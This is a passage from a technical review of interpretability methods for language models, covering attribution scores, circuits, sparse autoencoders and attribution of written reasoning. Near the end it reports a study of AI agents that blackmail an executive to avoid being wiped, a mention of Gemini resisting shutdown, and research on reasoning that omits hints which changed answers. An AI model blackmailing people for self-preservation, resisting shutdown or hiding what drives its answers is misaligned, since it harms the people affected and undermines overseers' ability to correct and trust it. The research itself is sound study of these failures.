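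For 100 inputs, even the more efficient method used between about 1,300 and 5,300 runs per text in the experiments, compared with the 32 that ContextCite often needs. The extra accuracy isn't always worth the extra runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads a model needs for maths problems, and a method that ignores interactions did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500. However, that comparison involved heads instead of words, and ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the runs its developers had used.

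Interactions are also harder to interpret than a list of words. ProxySPEX uses about 200 coefficients to describe a model's response to one film review or captioned image, and someone has to work out what they mean. Kang and colleagues tried to interpret the interactions in a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track, and asked whether it was true or false that "You should not pull the lever". The model chose false 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most harmful scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers infer from this interaction that the model may have been reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle.

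That explanation is plausible, and one way to test it would be to change "trolley" to "bus" and run the new prompt. The interaction scores can't predict the result, because they cover only what happens when the original words are hidden.

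## Whether the mechanism behind an answer can be identified

Knowing a model's answer to every possible input might not be enough to tell how it works the answers out. For example, a network might answer 1 if exactly one of two words is present in a text and 0 otherwise, a rule known as XOR. It could check that at least one word is present and then that they aren't both present. Or it could check for the first word without the second, then for the second without the first. Both methods give the same answers for all four possible inputs.

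Any score calculated from those answers must then be the same for both networks, which is the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues require. If a text contains both words, the answer is 0, and removing either word changes it to 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives (−1, −1) for both networks, and Shapley values give (0, 0) for both.

### Two ways to add

Trained networks also differ in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Many of the networks learned to place the numbers on a circle, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next (30° on a clock face).

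What happens next depends on the network. Some networks use what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

This involves multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The logit for a possible answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum from the slice that contains the midpoint. Its logit is

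|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the logits smaller when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases, but the Pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer gets a logit of 0. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

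A network with ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm, and one with constant attention weights learned the Pizza algorithm. Both reached perfect accuracy. Networks with attention settings between these two sometimes seemed to mix the algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy used circles.

Input gradients did help distinguish the two algorithms. A Pizza network depends on the sum of the two numbers' embeddings, so the gradients for the two numbers should be equal. A Clock network multiplies the embeddings, so the gradients usually differ. The average similarity between the two gradients was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

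This is consistent with the argument about XOR, because implementation invariance applies only to networks whose numerical outputs match on every input the method uses. The two networks choose the same answers but give them different logits, and a gradient also depends on how a network would respond to embeddings that belong to no number. A researcher can often tell a Clock from a Pizza by looking at the logits, but not from the chosen answers alone.

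The gradients were also informative because Zhong and colleagues had specific algorithms in mind. Equal gradients rule out the Clock algorithm, but many algorithms besides Pizza would also produce them. The researchers found stronger evidence for Pizza when they isolated a single circle and compared both formulas with the network's logits. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

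Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as two mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In a Pizza network, for example, one group of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number. Other groups have different spacings, and all the groups together single out one answer. On this view, the two networks use the same algorithm and differ only in how they carry out its steps.

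### One network with thousands of explanations

To test whether looking inside a network can identify the mechanism behind its answers, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made an exhaustive search possible. They searched for explanations in the two ways that researchers use on larger models.

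One way to identify a mechanism is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested each possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and 85 circuits still gave the right answers. They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its values into one range that stands for 0 and another that stands for 1. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

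The other way starts with a procedure and looks for units that could hold its intermediate results. Researchers then swap the values of those units between runs and check whether the answer changes as the procedure predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two procedures for XOR and found 159 sets of units and value ranges that passed every swap, including some for each procedure.

These totals overstate the number of rival theories. A circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as another circuit, and the same procedure in different units counts as another explanation. The circuit test is also easy to pass because XOR has only four cases. The finding that two different procedures passed every swap is harder to dismiss, because swapping internal values is also the main test of mechanisms in language models.

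The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first method and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation under the second method, and none did under the first. Training a network on up to four rules at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than a network trained only on XOR. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

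Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different entities but make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. In biology, a researcher can explain a neuron's firing by its ion channels or treat the firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, and neither description is more real.

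However, that argument is about descriptions at different levels or for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the level and purpose the same, so the two XOR procedures are competing accounts of the same units. Having several accounts is harmless as long as they predict the same effects for every change a user might make to the model. If their predictions differ for some change, at most one account is right, and the tests so far haven't shown which.

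Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving out any part. Wang and colleagues took a step in this direction with their completeness test on GPT-2 small, but their circuit did badly on it when they searched for the worst case.

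### Circuits that combine mechanisms

For language models, an exhaustive search is impossible, so researchers usually choose a set of prompts and look for one circuit that handles them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits on prompts other than the ones used to find them. They measured faithfulness as

[ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(G) − m(∅) ],

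where m is the average logit difference between the right answer and an alternative, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component's value replaced by one from a different prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

Two of their tasks were addition and entity binding, which uses prompts that list which object is in which box and stop just before naming the contents of one of them. They found one circuit for each task and a third for a dataset with equal numbers of both. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the top 5% of the model's connections:

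| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The third circuit mostly consists of two circuits joined together. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 28% in both. But its scores make it look like a single mechanism for both tasks, and a researcher who didn't know that the prompts were mixed could easily have tried to interpret it as one.

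The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing things like sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. The most striking failure was in entity binding, where a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

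Three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on that one task. A one-way failure may also only mean that one version needs everything the other needs and something more. All 9 pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 pairs based on Wang and colleagues' task with Mary and John did. A circuit found for one kind of sentence can therefore be a poor account of how a model handles a slightly different one.

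Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, then finding a separate circuit for every group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it doesn't mix mechanisms from different prompts, but it also doesn't show whether the model handles other prompts the same way.

### Attribution patching

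The circuits in that study came from scores for each connection, and researchers mostly don't compute such scores by patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and a large model has far too many. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If M is a measure of the output, such as a logit difference, a is a component's activation and δ is the change that a patch would make to it, then the true effect is

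Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

and the estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

Attribution patching is essentially gradient × input, with an internal activation in place of a word's embedding and that activation's value from another prompt in place of the baseline. It has the same weakness, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a patch can be large. Suppose the activation is a single number a, and the model's output is M(a) = a². Patching a from 1 to 3 raises the output from 1 to 9, an effect of 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × (3 − 1) = 4.

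Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine when such errors are large. They split the error into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the example, H is 2, so the first part is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is the whole error. They also define a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|).

An estimate with R close to 0 is probably accurate unless the remainder is large. In the example, R is 1, so the error is as large as the estimate. An error of that size could change an estimate's sign and make a component that opposes an answer appear to support it.

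Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the estimates comes from later parts of the network, which respond nonlinearly to the patch. Earlier corrections assumed that the error came from the patched component itself, for example because a neuron's response flattens out. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When Zhang and Wang corrected the estimates using only the component's curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

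Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass through the network. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one, much as integrated gradients follow a path. With five steps, this reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. They suggest using little computation to score every component, then correcting only those with a high R. The corrections bring the estimates closer to the true patching effects, but each estimate is still for patching one component alone. If each of two components can compensate when the other is patched, both effects can be correctly estimated as close to zero.

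### One family of methods

The similarity between attribution patching and word scores is part of a wider pattern. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers use the same few techniques to score input words, training examples and internal components. Here are some of their pairs:

| Technique | Scoring inputs | Scoring internal components |
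|---|---|---|
| Change something and measure the effect | Occlusion | Path patching |
| Average the effect over many combinations | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
| Use a gradient | Gradient × input | Attribution patching |
| Fit a weighted sum | LIME | COAR |

Research on mechanisms shares several problems with word scoring. Patching also needs a baseline, since someone has to choose the prompt that supplies the replacement value. Interactions cause trouble too, because the backup heads in GPT-2 small can hide the importance of the main ones, much as a repeated sentence can hide the importance of the original. Fully describing how n components interact could require 2ⁿ runs, as with words.

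But besides scoring components, a mechanistic account describes what a component represents and how later components use it, and those claims lead to testable predictions. For example, swapping California features for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt produced "Sacramento", a result nobody could have predicted from a score for the importance of the Texas features.

### Scoring internal features

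Researchers have also applied SHAP to internal features, since these can serve as inputs to a score. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained classifiers on features from a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small to predict whether a film-review sentence was positive. They scored each feature with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Then they strengthened or removed features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

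When the classifier was a small neural network, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The rankings also did not predict whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". Agreement among several methods is therefore weak evidence that their ranking is right about the model.

The SHAP scores explain the classifier, while the interventions change GPT-2, so SHAP could be entirely correct about which features the classifier uses even if GPT-2 uses others. A fairer test of SHAP would compute the scores from GPT-2's own logits.

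Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to create known changes in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, the methods identified the changed features fairly well, scoring 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.520 when they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence. Attribution graphs have a similar limitation because they leave out inactive features.

### Sparse autoencoders and random features

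A deeper worry is that the internal features may not be units that the model uses. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of learned directions,

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

with most of the weights zⱼ equal to zero. Researchers hope that the directions dⱼ match the concepts in which the model itself computes, but a good approximation doesn't guarantee this.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method can find the right directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others, as seems true of real models. Four types of sparse autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Missing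 rare features is a serious problem for anyone looking for an unusual cause of an unusual answer. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the others almost none.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some of the parts at random values. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These are their summary figures:

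| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of interpreting the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most for claims about mechanisms because researchers often cite a successful edit as evidence that a feature is part of how the model works. But edits using the partly random features were just as good.

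But "partly random" covers a range of restrictions. In the version that came closest to full training on the first two measures, each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as its cosine similarity to that point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't distinguish a well-learned set of features from a badly restricted one. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that trained features are no better than random ones.

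This study didn't test the transcoders behind attribution graphs, which are trained to imitate a model's computation instead of reproducing its activations. But transcoders also learn by matching numbers while keeping few features active, so the same check would be worth running on them. The Dallas experiments are somewhat less vulnerable to this problem, because they required five different replacements to produce five specific capitals. It would still be useful to know how often restricted features could pass that test.

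### The case against looking for mechanisms

Some critics think better methods will not solve these problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain decisions neuron by neuron.

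They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out some of what a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job. A short explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

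Their third argument is that the field has a poor record. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. In a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers took months to find the components involved in one task, and those components worked less well after a small change in the task's format. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that researchers should instead study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

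The list of failures also includes saliency maps, which score the input rather than identify a mechanism. But Rai and colleagues later found something very similar to the Chinchilla result across several tasks and models, so the criticism based on that result has held up well.

Williams and colleagues reject the comparison with tracking molecules because a mechanism can consist of large parts as well as small ones. Research on mechanisms therefore doesn't have to start with neurons. On this view, representation engineering could contribute to a mechanistic account if it showed how the patterns it finds interact to produce an answer. Much of the dispute is then about how large the parts should be.

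The compression argument gives strong reason to doubt that a few sentences can explain a whole model. It is weaker when applied to a single answer, because most of what a model has learned is irrelevant to any particular prompt. An explanation of "Austin", for example, doesn't have to cover how the model writes poetry. Such an explanation can still omit something important, and Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about one prompt in four suggests that short explanations are often unavailable even for single answers.

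Partial accounts can also lead to correct predictions about unusual cases. The circuit in GPT-2 small left much of the model unexplained, but it correctly implied that mentioning Mary a second time would cause errors. This is a counterexample to the claim that simplified explanations miss the exceptions, but one prediction about a small model is limited evidence against a criticism of the whole field.

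### Progress on a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, with four tasks and five models, for measuring whether the field is improving. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task. The other tests whether methods can locate a particular intermediate variable in the model's activations, by changing it and checking whether the answer changes as expected. In the first part, attribution patching, its relatives, and methods that learn which components to switch off did best. In the second, a method trained with labelled examples did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

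Mueller and colleagues say the results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress. Scores have since risen. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants found circuits more accurately by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects, and got better at locating variables by allowing for nonlinear representations.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 5.6 for finding circuits, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of components by repeatedly choosing a random number of them to keep and adjusting the ranking so that the remaining circuit still gives the right answer.

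However, a score of 5.6 means that the circuits describe the model poorly, even though they do the task well. The benchmark averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, using almost the same formula as Rai and colleagues, so a circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. At 5.6, the circuits on average favour the right answer over the alternative more than five times as strongly as the full model does. Arora and colleagues point out that the measure has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, so finding good small circuits may not raise a method's score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They therefore added a second measure that gives small circuits higher scores when they choose the right answer, and their method did well on that too.

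The benchmark shows that researchers are getting better at finding components that can perform a task. It provides less evidence that the model normally relies on these components, or that anyone understands what they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see mechanistic research as a possible route to safer models, but say it isn't clear that current methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

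### Evidence that would decide

The most direct evidence for one mechanism over another comes from an experiment whose result depends on which one the model uses. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could block the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" while leaving the route through Texas intact, and then do the reverse, keeping every activation within its normal range. If the model needed the Texas route, it should still answer "Austin" after the first change but not after the second. If it answered "Austin" both times, it would have two sufficient routes, and an explanation that mentioned only one would be incomplete.

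Researchers could test how reliable the methods are on networks whose mechanism is known. They could build pairs of language models that give the same answers, one using a table of cities and capitals and the other using a separate step to find the state. A team that hadn't seen how the models were made would then try to tell them apart. Word scores based only on the answers would have to fail this test, because the answers are the same. If circuit methods also failed, it would be hard to argue that they have an advantage over word scores.

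Each positive result also needs a control, such as a random circuit of the same size or a set of partly random features. A circuit should work on new versions of the task that researchers chose before searching for the circuit, because a good score on the original prompts can hide the presence of two mechanisms.

To answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, researchers would have to use their account of a model to predict how it will respond to unusual prompts, run those prompts, and compare their accuracy with that of people who spent the same time testing the model only through its inputs and outputs. Karvonen and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with descriptions of activations and found no benefit, but they did not include patching or attribution graphs.

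## Long answers and written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text becomes part of the input for the answer. Much of the prompt's influence on the answer may therefore pass through the written reasoning. A score that measures only the prompt's direct effect on the final token, with everything in between held fixed, leaves out this indirect influence.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much such scores miss. They gave Qwen3-8B a task that required finding several items scattered through a long text, and scored its correct answers with AttnLRP. When the model answered directly, 19% of the total score went to the prompt. When it reasoned first, the prompt's share fell to 7%, and most of the rest went to the reasoning.

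A low total for the prompt isn't necessarily a mistake, since the reasoning is the more immediate cause of the answer. But the ranking within the prompt also got worse. Pan and colleagues excluded the model's own text and checked how many of the prompt tokens needed for the answer were in the top 10%. The share fell from 26% to 9%, and a random ranking would put about 10% there.

Long answers also take a long time to explain, because most methods explain one token at a time. Pan and colleagues say that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours for a passage of 5,000 tokens.

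### Adding up the routes

Suppose a prompt says that a ticket costs £8 and that Anna buys three and pays with £30, then asks for her change. The model writes "The tickets cost £24" and answers "£6". The table uses invented numbers to show each sentence's share of the influence on the reasoning and on the answer.

| Sentence | Share of influence on the reasoning | Direct share of influence on the answer | Total for the prompt sentence |
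|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket costs £8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Anna buys three | 0.5 | 0 | 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| She pays with £30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.25 |
| The tickets cost £24 (reasoning) | | 0.7 | |

The score for the indirect route is the prompt sentence's share of the reasoning multiplied by the reasoning's share of the answer. Adding the score for the direct route gives the total. The direct scores alone rank the £30 first and give "Anna buys three" zero, although the answer would change to £14 if she bought two tickets.

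More reasoning sentences create more routes, some of them longer. The total is then the sum over all routes, which Ameisen and colleagues also use to prune their graphs, but here the nodes are pieces of text.

Multiplying the influence at each step assumes that a reasoning sentence passes on its sources' influence in the same proportions, whichever part of it the answer uses. If the model had written "Anna, who lives in Leeds, spent £24" and the answer needed only the £24, the calculation would still credit the part of the prompt that mentioned Leeds.

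### Chaining scores with CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) turns this calculation into a general method called CAGE. For each token the model writes, CAGE applies an ordinary scoring method to all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. It sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest to sum to 1, and adds up the contributions of the routes from the prompt to the passage of interest. The experiments used sentences as the units of text.

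The "attribution graphs" in the title link pieces of text to one another, whereas Anthropic's graphs contain features inside the model. Walker and Ewetz say that CAGE does not directly interpret the model's internal computation.

The experiments compared five scoring methods, with and without chaining, on Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen 3 (4B and 8B). In one dataset, the model had to list three of nine facts. Another, Math, contained multi-step maths questions with irrelevant sentences inserted. In the third, MorehopQA, the model had to combine facts from a passage, for example to find a film's director and then count letters in her first name.

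In deletion tests, chaining did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets. Some of the gains were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, but a gain with every method, model and dataset is unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper's headline gain of 40% comes from a different test, on Math only, which counts a relevant sentence as covered if its score is within 50% of an equal share of the credit. This standard is generous. In the paper's illustrated example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, starting with a relevant one, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would get full marks. The gain also depends heavily on the scoring method, averaging 90% for removing sentences but only 4% for integrated gradients.

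Because CAGE discards negative scores, it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative scores and leaving out the scaling, but got worse results. When they scored sentences by removal on Qwen 3 8B, the deletion score (where lower is better) was 0.186 for CAGE, 0.214 for the version with negative scores and 0.241 with no chaining.

### Other ways to score a long response

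Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, traces an answer back through the reasoning in stages. It scores how much earlier tokens contributed to the answer, then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights and explains the weighted reasoning in the same way. Because it handles a whole passage at once, it ran more than 130 times faster than existing methods.

Following only a few routes can miss an influence that is spread over many weak ones. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give an example in which a model that reads images relied on an officer's cap in a photo. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st by its strongest single route and 2nd by all routes together. They presumably chose the example for its large contrast, but it shows how far the rankings can differ.

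Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid chaining by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. They keep the response's text fixed, mask the prompt tokens under study, and measure

ΔF = log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | masked prompt).

DeltaTrace then gives each masked token a score, which can be negative, and the scores add up to ΔF. In one deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace did best on the other three, in which the model had to look up two, four or eight separate items.

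But explaining the whole response is different from explaining the answer. If the ticket prompt also told the model to reason in French, that instruction would get a high score even though the answer would still be £6 in change, because the French text would be very unlikely without it. Liang and colleagues' formula can also score the answer alone, but it then holds the reasoning fixed as context, so the score again leaves out the prompt's indirect effects through the reasoning.

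### Resampling a sentence

Another approach is to let the model write its reasoning again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a piece of reasoning off just before a given sentence and had the model continue 100 times. They did the same with the sentence kept. Continuations that began with a similar sentence say little about the effect of losing it, so they used only those that began with a clearly different one. The sentence's importance is

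Σₐ p(a | different sentence) × log [ p(a | different sentence) / p(a | this sentence) ],

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the sentence makes no difference. If the model splits evenly between two answers without the sentence and 80–20 with it, the importance is about 0.22.

One study tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It examined one correct and one incorrect response to each problem. The responses averaged 144 sentences, so explaining one response takes about 14,000 partial reruns, or about 100 per sentence.

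One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs three binary digits and each of the other four 6s needs four. For its first twelve sentences, the model's reasoning was leading to 20, which is the result of counting four digits for every 6. In the thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer then rose sharply.

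Earlier studies measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer at once. That test misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point. Forced answers make calculations look most important, while resampling gives more importance to sentences that make a plan or go back on an earlier step. This makes sense if the calculations mostly follow from the plan.

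Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The effects correlated positively with the resampling results for 19 of the 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20, too weak for either method to replace the other. They note that the two methods measure partly different things, and that blocking attention may push the model out of distribution.

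### Thoughts that come back

When researchers delete an idea from a model's written reasoning, the model may write it again a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts this took.

They applied the method to a fictional scenario in which an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, taking roughly one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the outcome. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, compared with the 0.22 above. Sentences that planned the blackmail were more important.

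This result fits with Google DeepMind's finding that a survival drive was a poor explanation for Gemini's resistance to shutdown. But it shows only that the *sentences* about survival had little effect. A model could act on a motive it never writes down, so Macar and colleagues say their evidence is not definitive.

They also compared ways of adding a sentence to the model's reasoning, for example one that expresses doubt about the plan. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other responses had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An edit to a model's reasoning may have no effect simply because the added sentence didn't fit.

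### Models seen only through their outputs

Resampling requires a way to make the model continue from the middle of its own reasoning, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, work only from the text of prompts and responses. They train one network to give real prompt–response pairs a lower score, called energy, than mismatched ones. A second network then learns to choose the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of the response. If E is the energy, x the prompt, m the selection and y the sentence to explain, its training minimises

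E(selected part of x, y) − E(rest of x, y) + λ × Σ|mᵢ|.

The selected sentences should therefore match y and the others should not, and the penalty keeps the selection short. Once trained, the second network explains new responses without querying the model again.

Rezaee and colleagues report competitive results but describe the method as observational rather than causal. The trained network learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences, but that correlation alone doesn't show that a prompt sentence affected the response. Editing the prompt tests the effect directly, so the network is mainly useful when someone has many responses to explain or can no longer query the model.

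### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can omit something that changed the answer. Macar and colleagues credit this finding to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In a typical experiment, researchers add a remark to a multiple-choice question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model then chooses B more often, but its reasoning may never mention the professor.

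How often models mention a hint depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The second figure may be less alarming than it looks, because if the model would have solved a puzzle anyway, the hint didn't change the answer and omitting it doesn't mislead the reader.

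Editing the prompt is the most direct way to find out whether a hint changed the answer. Macar and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. With this many runs, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 7 points, so a few of the weaker effects may be due to chance. The comparison doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, but it can only test a hint that someone already suspects.

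They then investigated how the hint worked. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, pasted its opening sentences under the question with the hint removed, and let the model continue. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. They conclude that a hint nudges many small decisions along the way, and that the reasoning is biased but genuine.

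The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because any reasoning that ends in B should make B more likely as more of it is pasted in, whether or not a hint produced it. A better test would compare the hinted reasoning with reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Another of their results does compare responses with and without a hint. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

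The pasting experiment also suggests that an ordinary word score would miss the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of fresh runs with the hint and 20% without it. If the full reasoning stays in place, the model might give that answer 98% of the time with the hint and 97% without it. A leave-one-out score for the hint would be close to zero, although the hint raised the rate by 40 percentage points in fresh runs.

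Chaining could recover some of this influence. Suppose each reasoning sentence gets 2% of its influence directly from the hint, 8% from the rest of the prompt and 90% from earlier reasoning. Once CAGE traces that 90% back to the prompt, the hint's share is 2 out of every 10, or 20%. But this only works if the underlying method can detect the hint's small effect on every sentence. Walker and Ewetz did not test CAGE on hints.

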